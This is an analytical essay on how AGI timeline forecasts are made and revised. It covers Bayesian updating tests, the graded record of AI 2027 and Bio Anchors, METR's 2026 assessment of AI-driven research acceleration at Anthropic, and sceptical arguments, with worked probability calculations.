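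If Kelly is broadly right, critics can't assume that AI forecasters will refuse to change their beliefs when a predicted date passes. But reacting to a failed prediction doesn't earn the forecasters much credit, since Martin's followers did that too. A harder test is whether forecasters change their beliefs in response to evidence before the deadline, and by the right amount.

### Why a forecaster cannot plan to change her mind

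A rational forecaster cannot expect to revise in a known direction. If she knows that next month she will think AGI by 2035 more likely than she does today, she already has a reason to think so and should raise her probability now. Her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next month, weighted by how likely each one is:

E[*p*(next month)] = *p*(today)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Divisible Updating*, a paper on theories of belief change, notes that beliefs have this property whenever people update them by Bayes' rule.

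Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and thinks the next big model is as likely to impress her as to disappoint her. If an impressive model would raise her estimate to 45%, a disappointing one must lower it to 15%, so that the two average to 30%. If she would excuse the disappointment and stay at 30%, the average is 37.5%, which is inconsistent with her current estimate. Someone who treats good news as evidence and bad news as a temporary setback makes this mistake, and a sceptic can make it in reverse.

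The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event. It does not apply to a median date, which can move later year after year without anyone being irrational. Imagine that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The median is then always between six and seven years away, and it slips by a year every year, which looks just like date-setting. But the probability of AGI within the original ten years behaves properly. It starts at 65%. After one year it has either jumped to 100%, because AGI arrived, or fallen to 61%:

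0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.613 = 0.651

A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year can't keep doing so forever. If that estimate were right, there would be only a 12% chance of twenty years passing without AGI, so by then she should suspect that it was too high.

Repeated moves in the same direction are more suspicious when passing time doesn't explain them. Eli Lifland moved his median for AGI earlier four times in a row between 2021 and the end of 2024. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all four would have gone earlier one time in sixteen. That is weak evidence that he was moving too slowly towards early dates. He initially discounted the views of people drawn to AI safety, perhaps too much.

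### How much movement is too much

Forecasters can also change their minds too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test for this. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero when the matter is settled. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. If *p* is today's probability and *q* is tomorrow's, this follows in one line from the rule that *q* must average *p*:

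E[(*q* − *p*)²] = E[*q*²] − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*) − E[*q*(1 − *q*)]

In other words, people whose beliefs move a lot ought, on average, to end up much surer than they began.

Take an invented forecaster whose probability of AGI by some fixed year goes from 10% to 40%, down to 15% and up to 60%.

Movement: 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.45² = 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.2025 = 0.355

Uncertainty at the start: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

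Uncertainty at the end: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Her beliefs have changed a great deal, and she is less sure than when she started. She seems to have overreacted to each piece of news.

But the equality holds only on average, and a single path can be far from it. If somebody else starts at 10% and learns the answer at once, nine times out of ten the answer is no and the movement is 0.01, while one time in ten it is yes and the movement is 0.81. Neither figure equals the 0.09 reduction in uncertainty, but their weighted average does.

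For any rational forecaster who starts at 10%, movement so far plus remaining uncertainty must average 0.09. On the restless path, the sum is 0.595. Because the sum is never negative and averages 0.09, it can reach 0.595 at most 15% of the time (0.09 / 0.595). So a perfectly rational person could follow this path through an unlucky run of conflicting evidence. Critics also tend to pick out the forecasters whose estimates have swung the most, which makes such runs easy to find. A convincing case of overreaction would need evidence from many forecasters or many questions.

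Running this test on the AI safety community requires the same people's probabilities for the same event over several years, so published medians are not enough. The AI Futures Project, for example, has changed its headline milestone from AGI to an Automated Coder (full automation of coding) and then to a superhuman AI researcher.

Research on other kinds of forecasting suggests what the test might find. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence in an experiment, in betting markets and in financial markets. If AI forecasters are similar, they make too much of a single product launch and too little of several years of steady progress.

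### The AI 2027 authors' record

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons in unusual detail, including reasons to distrust its methods. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their earlier approach, based on the length of tasks AI could complete, had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what length would indicate an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. When the project moved its dates earlier again in April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues opened with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

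Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that predicted the next five years of AI before ChatGPT existed. In its introduction to *AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten said that he "got it all right", then qualified the claim. He had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI-written propaganda that he expected did not appear.

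It was still a good forecast, and both of the dates it got wrong were too late. But Scott Alexander, who judged it, had just written a scenario with Kokotajlo and was introducing that scenario to his readers. We also remember this post partly because it came true. To score it fairly, we would need to compare it with what other well-informed people were predicting in 2021, and with forgotten posts.

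*AI 2027* was easier to grade because it made so many specific claims. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that vague scenarios are more likely to be true, but he thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when each is unlikely. In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared its own scenario with what had happened in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

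| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months, by the authors' estimate |
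| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | About where the authors had thought it already was at the start |

Overall, they estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted that range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

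An obvious objection is that the authors graded themselves, deciding which predictions to count, how to average them and what to compare them with. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 104% of the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory from their model, but at only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. The authors reported both figures, although the first alone would have made their forecast look better. Their headline figure was also lower than the 75% or 84% they would have got by averaging the individual predictions. They avoided that method because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and they did not want those to dominate.

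The prediction about AI's speed-up of research did especially badly because its starting point was wrong. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, someone from the *AI 2027* side explained that the low score mostly reflected a revised view of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, rather than of how fast that help was growing. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had published the scenario before METR released a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. That is a fair explanation, but the prediction was still wrong. Other parts of the scenario can't be scored yet. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade whether a model was "aligned" until something goes seriously wrong, and the scenario's most alarming ending depends on whether models are aligned.

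Outsiders have graded the forecasts too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued in November 2026 that the scenario's forecast of how long a task AI could complete was more than a hundred times too high for real work at OpenAI and Google. His grade is much lower than the authors' own because he compared the forecast with the messier jobs that researchers give to AI, while they compared it with METR's software tests. He acknowledges that the authors had warned of a gap between the two.

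Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had overestimated progress, but argues that as a group they should not change their views much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make the boldest predictions about test scores, so the error counts against them more. However, forecasters in the survey that the AI Futures Project cites underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

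The boldest failed predictions on another list, *2025 in AI predictions*, came from enthusiasts. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, by his own definition, before the year ended. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem in 2025. None of these things happened, although one miss at 60% is only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

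### One wrong number in Bio Anchors

In the early 2020s the community's most influential forecast put AGI in the 2050s. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published it in her 2020 report Biological Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the computing power of a human brain. She then estimated how fast "effective compute" was growing, meaning the computation companies could afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. The forecast date was the year when effective compute would reach the amount needed to train an AGI.

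As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts, Cotra got the strange-looking parts of this roughly right, including the enormous spending on data centres. She went badly wrong on algorithms. She assumed that they became about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, she had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year when it was really growing 10.7-fold. The gap to close was about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². At constant growth that takes

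log(10¹²) / log(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or log(10¹²) / log(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Cotra's own calculation was more elaborate but sensitive to the same number. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, which measured how much less computation it took each year to match a 2012 image-recognition program. Progress on that fairly easy task was much slower than progress at the frontier, and she then adjusted her estimate to assume even slower progress. She also said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist focused on that admission, and Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because it treated uncertain quantities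 as fixed. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

Bio Anchors, the community's best-known forecast, predicted AGI in the 2050s and rounded an uncertain number towards a later date. A group that needed the end to be near would be unlikely to do that, so the forecast is evidence against the view that the community has always preached that AGI is imminent. It's too early to say that the forecast was wrong by twenty years, because AGI has not arrived and Astral Codex Ten is comparing Cotra's date with other people's current expectations. So far, only her inputs have been tested and found wrong. The newer models have a similar weakness, since one badly chosen number can move their dates by a decade too.

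### Selection, deference and careers

Good records and published reasons do not rule out a social explanation. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so forecasts in the field would skew early even if the evidence were poor. This selection effect could explain why the community's forecasts are earlier than other people's, but not why individuals change theirs. Kokotajlo, for example, has revised his median forecast for AGI many times since 2018. Measuring the effect would require forecasts from people before they joined the field, and from people who read the same arguments but went to work elsewhere.

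Deference can distort forecasts even when everyone is honest. Suppose a new report justifies tripling the odds of AGI by some date. Five people read it and say they have changed their minds, and a sixth triples her odds after hearing from each of them, as if each had separate evidence. If she started at 10%, she should move to 25%, but she ends up at 96% because she has counted the same report five times.

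Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed in August 2026 about when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, but by November both expected one in 2027. Strong evidence may have brought them together, or one may have deferred to the other. An organiser could tell the difference by collecting forecasts privately before anyone discussed the evidence. If those forecasts converged just as closely, deference would not be the explanation. Learning should also bring outsiders' forecasts closer once they see the same evidence, which deference inside the community should not do.

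Careers and status could also push people toward early dates. An early date attracts readers and donors, and it is unpleasant to tell your friends that you no longer share their main worry. If such pressures matter, people should give earlier dates in public than in anonymous surveys, as AI Impacts found for older forecasts, and should move their dates later after leaving the field. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date later despite some bad press, with newspapers reporting that he had postponed the end of the world. He could also have wanted to avoid embarrassment if his 2027 forecast failed, but that would not easily explain why he moved back to 2027 in November 2026, less than fourteen months before the end of that year.

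METR, whose November report prompted the latest revision, faces these pressures too. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors during the investigation. The co-author declined, and METR's rules would now require someone in that position to withdraw. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people who work there. Those ties might make METR too ready to believe Anthropic's account of its own progress, or they might equally make it reluctant to embarrass the company, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

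Sceptics face similar pressures. A professor who has spent ten years calling AGI a fantasy will find it hard to stop, and an academic may avoid the subject for fear of sounding like a cultist. Investors who dislike regulation have a reason to think the danger is remote. If Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues held on to their theory about stubborn believers more firmly than the believers held on to their prediction of a flood. Scott Alexander complains that many critics of Bio Anchors took its uncertainty to mean there was nothing to worry about, even though AGI could also arrive earlier than an uncertain forecast predicts.

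Some sceptics do submit to the same tests. One wanted to be able to gloat at Christmas 2027, but realised that it wouldn't count unless he had published a prediction. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which he posted on the rationalists' own forum, says that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues had invited people to debate *AI 2027* and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

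Dissent about dates is plainly safe within the community. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, explained in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* why it doubted the most aggressive official forecast of any AI company. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's whole method and remained as influential as ever. It is harder to know how safe it is to doubt the danger itself. Someone who came to think AI harmless would probably leave for another job without being pushed, so the range of opinion among those who stay is little evidence of how the community treats such doubts.

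### The argument over November's revision

Safety writers criticised the AI Futures Project's November revision from opposite sides. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that anyone who made a major change because of METR's report had previously made a mistake. In a later post he asked, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published an estimate that its progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had nevertheless expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

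By the martingale argument, if the forecasters could have predicted what METR would find, they should have changed their forecasts before it reported. But a company has reasons to exaggerate its progress, so a forecaster who half believed Anthropic could reasonably change their forecast when outsiders confirmed its account. Mowshowitz says he had already made the major changes to his own forecast.

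In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thought that people were "updating too quickly". He had published an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed it, but grew less comfortable with his position over the following weeks. He pointed out that METR had studied how much AI speeds up AI research, not whether automated research would lead to AI that beats top experts at everything. People who forecast later dates usually doubt the second step, because AI may need data from other fields that AI research can't supply.

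If superintelligence has to come through automated research, its probability is the chance of a superhuman AI researcher multiplied by the chance that superintelligence follows. Suppose someone raises the first chance, by the end of 2027, from 20% to 70%, but keeps the second at 30%. Her probability of superintelligence by that date rises from 6% to 21%, which is a large increase but still well short of the 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues gave for AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks. To reach their range, she would also have to raise her 30% estimate, and METR's report gives her no reason to do so.

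The revision also relies partly on a model that had just failed to predict the speed-up METR reported. The forecasters examined several explanations for the failure and reached no firm conclusion. They then kept the model and used only the rare simulations that matched METR's figure. This is the right procedure if the model was sound and something unlikely happened, but if the model was wrong, the simulations that matched may still be wrong about what comes next.

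Outsiders can check the project's arithmetic but not all of its evidence, because Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who was among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed far more and better evidence.

The forecast for 2027 can at least be proven wrong soon. But it assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the forecasters are urging companies to pause. If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, they could blame a slowdown for the delay, perhaps correctly. To prevent that dispute, they could state now how long a pause would have to last, and at how many companies, to excuse a missed forecast.

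## How probable near-term AGI is on the evidence

The field of AI research began with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and seventy years of work have not produced AGI. Those two facts are enough for a first estimate of when it might arrive. The estimate leaves out everything people have learned about the technology, so excitement about a new model cannot move it earlier.

Laplace's rule, which gave the next doomsday prophecy a 0.5% chance, can treat each year of AI research as a trial. After seventy failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is

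*k* / (71 + *k*)

This comes to 6.6% for the next five years and 12.3% for the next ten.

The rule starts far too high here, as it did for the first prophet. It would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If the first year's chance was instead 1 in 300, the same reasoning gives

*k* / (369 + *k*)

or 1.3% for five years and 2.6% for ten.

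The figure of 1 in 300 comes from Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" for Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how likely AGI should seem to someone who knew only when AI research began, how much work had gone into it, and how other ambitious projects had fared. He looked at technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed society, and how long famous mathematical conjectures had stood before being proved. From these comparisons, he put the chance of success in the first year of research between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. His central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

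The starting year can matter as much as the first-year chance. Someone might say serious attempts began only in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and most of the field changed direction.

| Chance in the first year | Research begins | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1956 | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 300 | 1956 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
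| 1 in 2 | 2012 | 25% | 40% |
| 1 in 300 | 2012 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The later start more than triples the ten-year probability under Laplace's rule, because it counts fewer failures. The start date hardly matters with the lower first-year chance, because someone who always expected a long wait would learn little from either fourteen or seventy failures.

Counting years also gives 1965, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson's 8% is higher than 2.6% mainly because he also counted trials by research effort and computing power, both of which have grown enormously. Suppose the next ten years will contain as much research as the past seventy. If each trial is one seventieth of the research done so far, and the first had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI, the next ten years contain seventy more trials and the probability of AGI in that time is 70/439, or about 16%.

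A person who ignored all recent progress could reasonably put the probability of AGI in the next ten years anywhere from about 2% to 16%. Taking recent progress into account would then raise or lower that estimate.

### Test scores and the length of tasks

The best-known measure of recent AI progress is METR's time horizon. Ordinary tests become useless once models score close to 100%, and scores on different tests cannot be compared. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided these problems by combining three sets of software tasks and placing them on one scale according to how long people needed to do them. The tasks range from some that take a second to some that take an expert a day.

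For each AI model, METR then fits a curve that relates success to the length of the task. In simplified form, if a person needs time *t* for a task, the model's chance of completing it is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter, and if *b* is 1 it is a quarter as long. A horizon of four hours therefore refers to work that takes a *person* four hours. The model may finish it in ten minutes.

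In early 2025 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed faulty ones, and a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, then put the recent rate at tenfold a year. The post predicted that this rate would fall in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and they could not keep increasing it so fast once it took up a large share of their budgets.

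Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study did not imply AGI in five years and was even evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The faster trend has weakened the second point, but the first still stands because every task in the study had a clear goal and a result that a computer could check. Much professional work has neither feature. A lawyer, for example, has to find out what the client really wants, and nobody may know for years whether the advice was good.

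METR based its human times on skilled programmers who were new to the tasks. Naam cites an estimate that someone who already knew the code might be as much as ten times faster. A task that METR rates at twelve hours may therefore take little more than an hour for the person whose job it is.

AI systems have improved quickly on many different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from these tests into one score, and the top score has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as it did before. This is evidence that AGI is nearer, because the top score could have levelled off instead. However, the index can't show how far away AGI is, because nobody knows what score AGI would get.

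### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders normally see only the models that companies release. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how fast its unreleased models were improving and how much AI was contributing to that improvement. METR published its findings on 5 November.

According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time researchers. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about fifteen people. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests. The team did not try the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so they relied on Anthropic's records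 to judge how good the models were.

The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR found that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in its document on its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released.

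Finding the cause was harder than finding the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, then progress was running at

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

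times its old pace because of AI. That matches the speed-up the AI Futures Project used when it moved its forecasts in November.

Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant at this stage, and METR said that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. It saw signs that they would soon do more without help, and it saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But METR admitted that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation and that it was not confident about them.

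Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other companies go faster too.

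McCandlish's explanation is believable, and there is at least one sign that METR did not simply repeat what Anthropic wanted to tell investors before its stock-market debut. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said publicly that the August report, on the whole, "understates the level of acceleration".

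### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected to METR's account in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Epoch's index began to rise faster in 2024, and most people have credited "reasoning" models, which companies train by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the whole speed-up came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

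Each company had therefore sped up once. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's speedup, because the assistants of 2024 were not good enough. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup could not have come from the same improvement in training, made a year later. If it did, the acceleration might be over, and it would be unlikely to spread to the rest of the industry, which has already sped up.

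METR partly agrees. It thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. That shift is plausible, but the evidence for it is redacted.

The same data also allow for a sudden jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. One version that fitted well showed a jump when Anthropic's large Mythos model arrived, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. A jump comes from a one-off change, such as training a much bigger model. dprkay concluded that progress had probably run at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old pace. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a factor, and one of them considered it the biggest. Another researcher's preferred explanation appears in the published report only as "[redacted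 non-AI factor]".

Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The date of AGI depends on the best models that any company has, and a company that moves from third place to first can double its own pace while the best available models improve no faster than before.

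Given these alternatives, 1.7 is a guess near the middle of a wide range. AI's contribution is not zero under any of them, but at the low end it is close to zero.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra did not take part in her METR colleagues' investigation or see the unredacted report, but she drew a far more dramatic conclusion from the public version. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

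Her reasoning has three steps. AI gets better through more training compute and through better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Next, finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to

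√(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Diminishing returns also set in sooner when progress is faster, so Cotra thinks that after several months at the new pace, researchers may need to work about ten times as fast as before. She describes this as putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

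The answer depends heavily on the starting number. If algorithms and compute contributed equally in the past, an overall speed-up of *s* requires algorithms to improve 2*s* − 1 times as fast, which takes (2*s* − 1)² times as much labour. The table leaves out Cotra's last step.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed-up needed in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
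| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not be surprised by an acceleration of either 1.3 or 3, so its report is compatible with almost the whole range in the table.

Cotra notes that her estimate of ten agrees well with informal polls in which Anthropic's employees reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express describes that figure as double what they had reported a few months earlier. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up one person does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found a similar staff survey of little use, citing its small sample and how it framed its questions.

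Other estimates are lower. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the figure and concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, provided the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic's staff also reported a fourfold gain from the Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold speed-up "very unlikely", but said that such a speed-up would bring AGI much closer.

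Better AI could speed up research, which would produce still better AI sooner, and so on. If acceleration compounds in this way, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A toy calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Call two years of progress at the old pace one step. Anthropic took about a year over its latest step. Suppose each step doubles the pace of research. The next step then takes six months, the one after it three months, and the total time for all future steps never exceeds a year:

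6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

If each step raises the pace by only 20%, the steps take 10 months, then about 8, then about 7, and the total approaches five years. If new ideas get harder to find as fast as AI improves at finding them, every step takes a year and progress doesn't accelerate. Physical limits would stop real progress long before an infinite number of steps, but the first few are enough to make the difference between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2040.

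Nobody has measured how much each step raises the pace. That would require data from several successive accelerations, and METR has found at most one, at one company, and its cause is disputed. Cotra calls her extrapolation naive, and it is best read as a warning that the fast case is now possible. It should raise anyone's probability of AGI in 2027 or 2028, but not enough to make those dates likely without another reason to think the acceleration will compound.

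### The case for a low figure

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has the best data on the sceptical side, because they come from inside the AI companies. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their AI systems succeed at real research jobs of various lengths. At an 80% success rate, Google's systems could handle jobs of about nine minutes and OpenAI's could handle jobs of about sixteen, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward for jobs that were ambiguous or impossible. Based on their test scores, Google's systems would be expected to handle jobs 41 times as long, and OpenAI's jobs 33 times as long. Benjamin Todd, using Anthropic's index, had estimated that the most powerful models could manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

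In real jobs, the person who asks for the work leaves things out, the software tools break, and nobody has written down what a good result would look like. Naam also reports that the length of the jobs OpenAI's systems could handle grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted from the tests, so the gap between test results and real work is widening.

His figures and METR's can both be correct. An assistant that reliably does sixteen-minute jobs, and often succeeds at longer ones, could save a researcher a great deal of time if she checks its work. METR found AI useful in this way. But AI would need far longer horizons to do research without people. Suppose it had to do jobs that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes a little over nine doublings, so AI would get there around the end of 2029 if the length doubles every four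 months, or in early 2036 if it doubles every year. The one-month threshold is arbitrary, and AI could be very useful well short of it, but even the slower path leads to something like an automated researcher within ten years.

A weak feedback loop is the larger problem for anyone who expects a sudden take-off. If AI only shortens tasks that researchers still have to plan and check, their attention soon limits progress. A researcher who spends half her time on decisions that AI cannot make can at most double her output, however much AI speeds up the rest of her work.

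Money is another limit. dprkay points out that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers were spending about $7,500 a day on AI by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost to the company is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before AI costs far more than the researcher does. The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning also can't keep doubling once it is most of the total.

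Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that language models can become AGI at all. LeCun argues that a system trained mainly to predict text does not acquire a good model of the physical world, which it would need in order to plan. Marcus argues that such systems fail when a problem differs too much from those in their training, and that they need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. Today's models differ somewhat from the systems the two men first criticised, because they also learn by trial and error and use other software. Marcus could reply that AI companies concede his point when they add tools to a language model.

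Their argument is about a method, and so it says less about dates than it seems to. LeCun himself said in October 2024 that human-level AI might be ten years away, by the different route that he favours. Imagine someone who is 80% sure that language models cannot become AGI. If they can, she gives them a 50% chance of doing so by 2036. If they cannot, she gives every other approach together a 5% chance. Her probability of AGI by 2036 is

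0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%

She agrees with LeCun and Marcus about the technology, and she still has one chance in seven of seeing AGI within ten years.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly for the same reason, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This gives good reason to expect offices in 2035 to look more familiar than AI companies predict. But slow adoption does not prevent a laboratory from building a system that could do nearly all cognitive work, so the argument is more relevant to the consequences of AGI than to its date.

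If AI can learn some jobs only by doing them, the date of AGI also depends on when employers let AI try them. A company can give a model millions of programming problems with answers that a computer can check, but it has no such supply of successful mergers or well-run schools.

### A credence of one in ten thousand

Together, these doubts could lead someone to put the probability of AGI by 2035 below 1 in 10,000 and conclude that it is not worth thinking about. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends very low probabilities in general. It is mainly about catastrophe, but its reasoning would also apply to AGI. It objects to giving every frightening possibility at least a 1% or 5% chance, and points out that the chance of tossing twenty heads in a row is below one in a million. It argues that probabilities in large systems tend to be very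 close to 0 or 1, and that past industrial and scientific revolutions all slowed down long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

The essay is right that no event should be given a 1% chance merely because people can imagine it. But the coin example works only if you are sure the coins are fair. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the person tossing them is using two-headed coins, the probability of twenty heads is about one in a thousand rather than one in a million.

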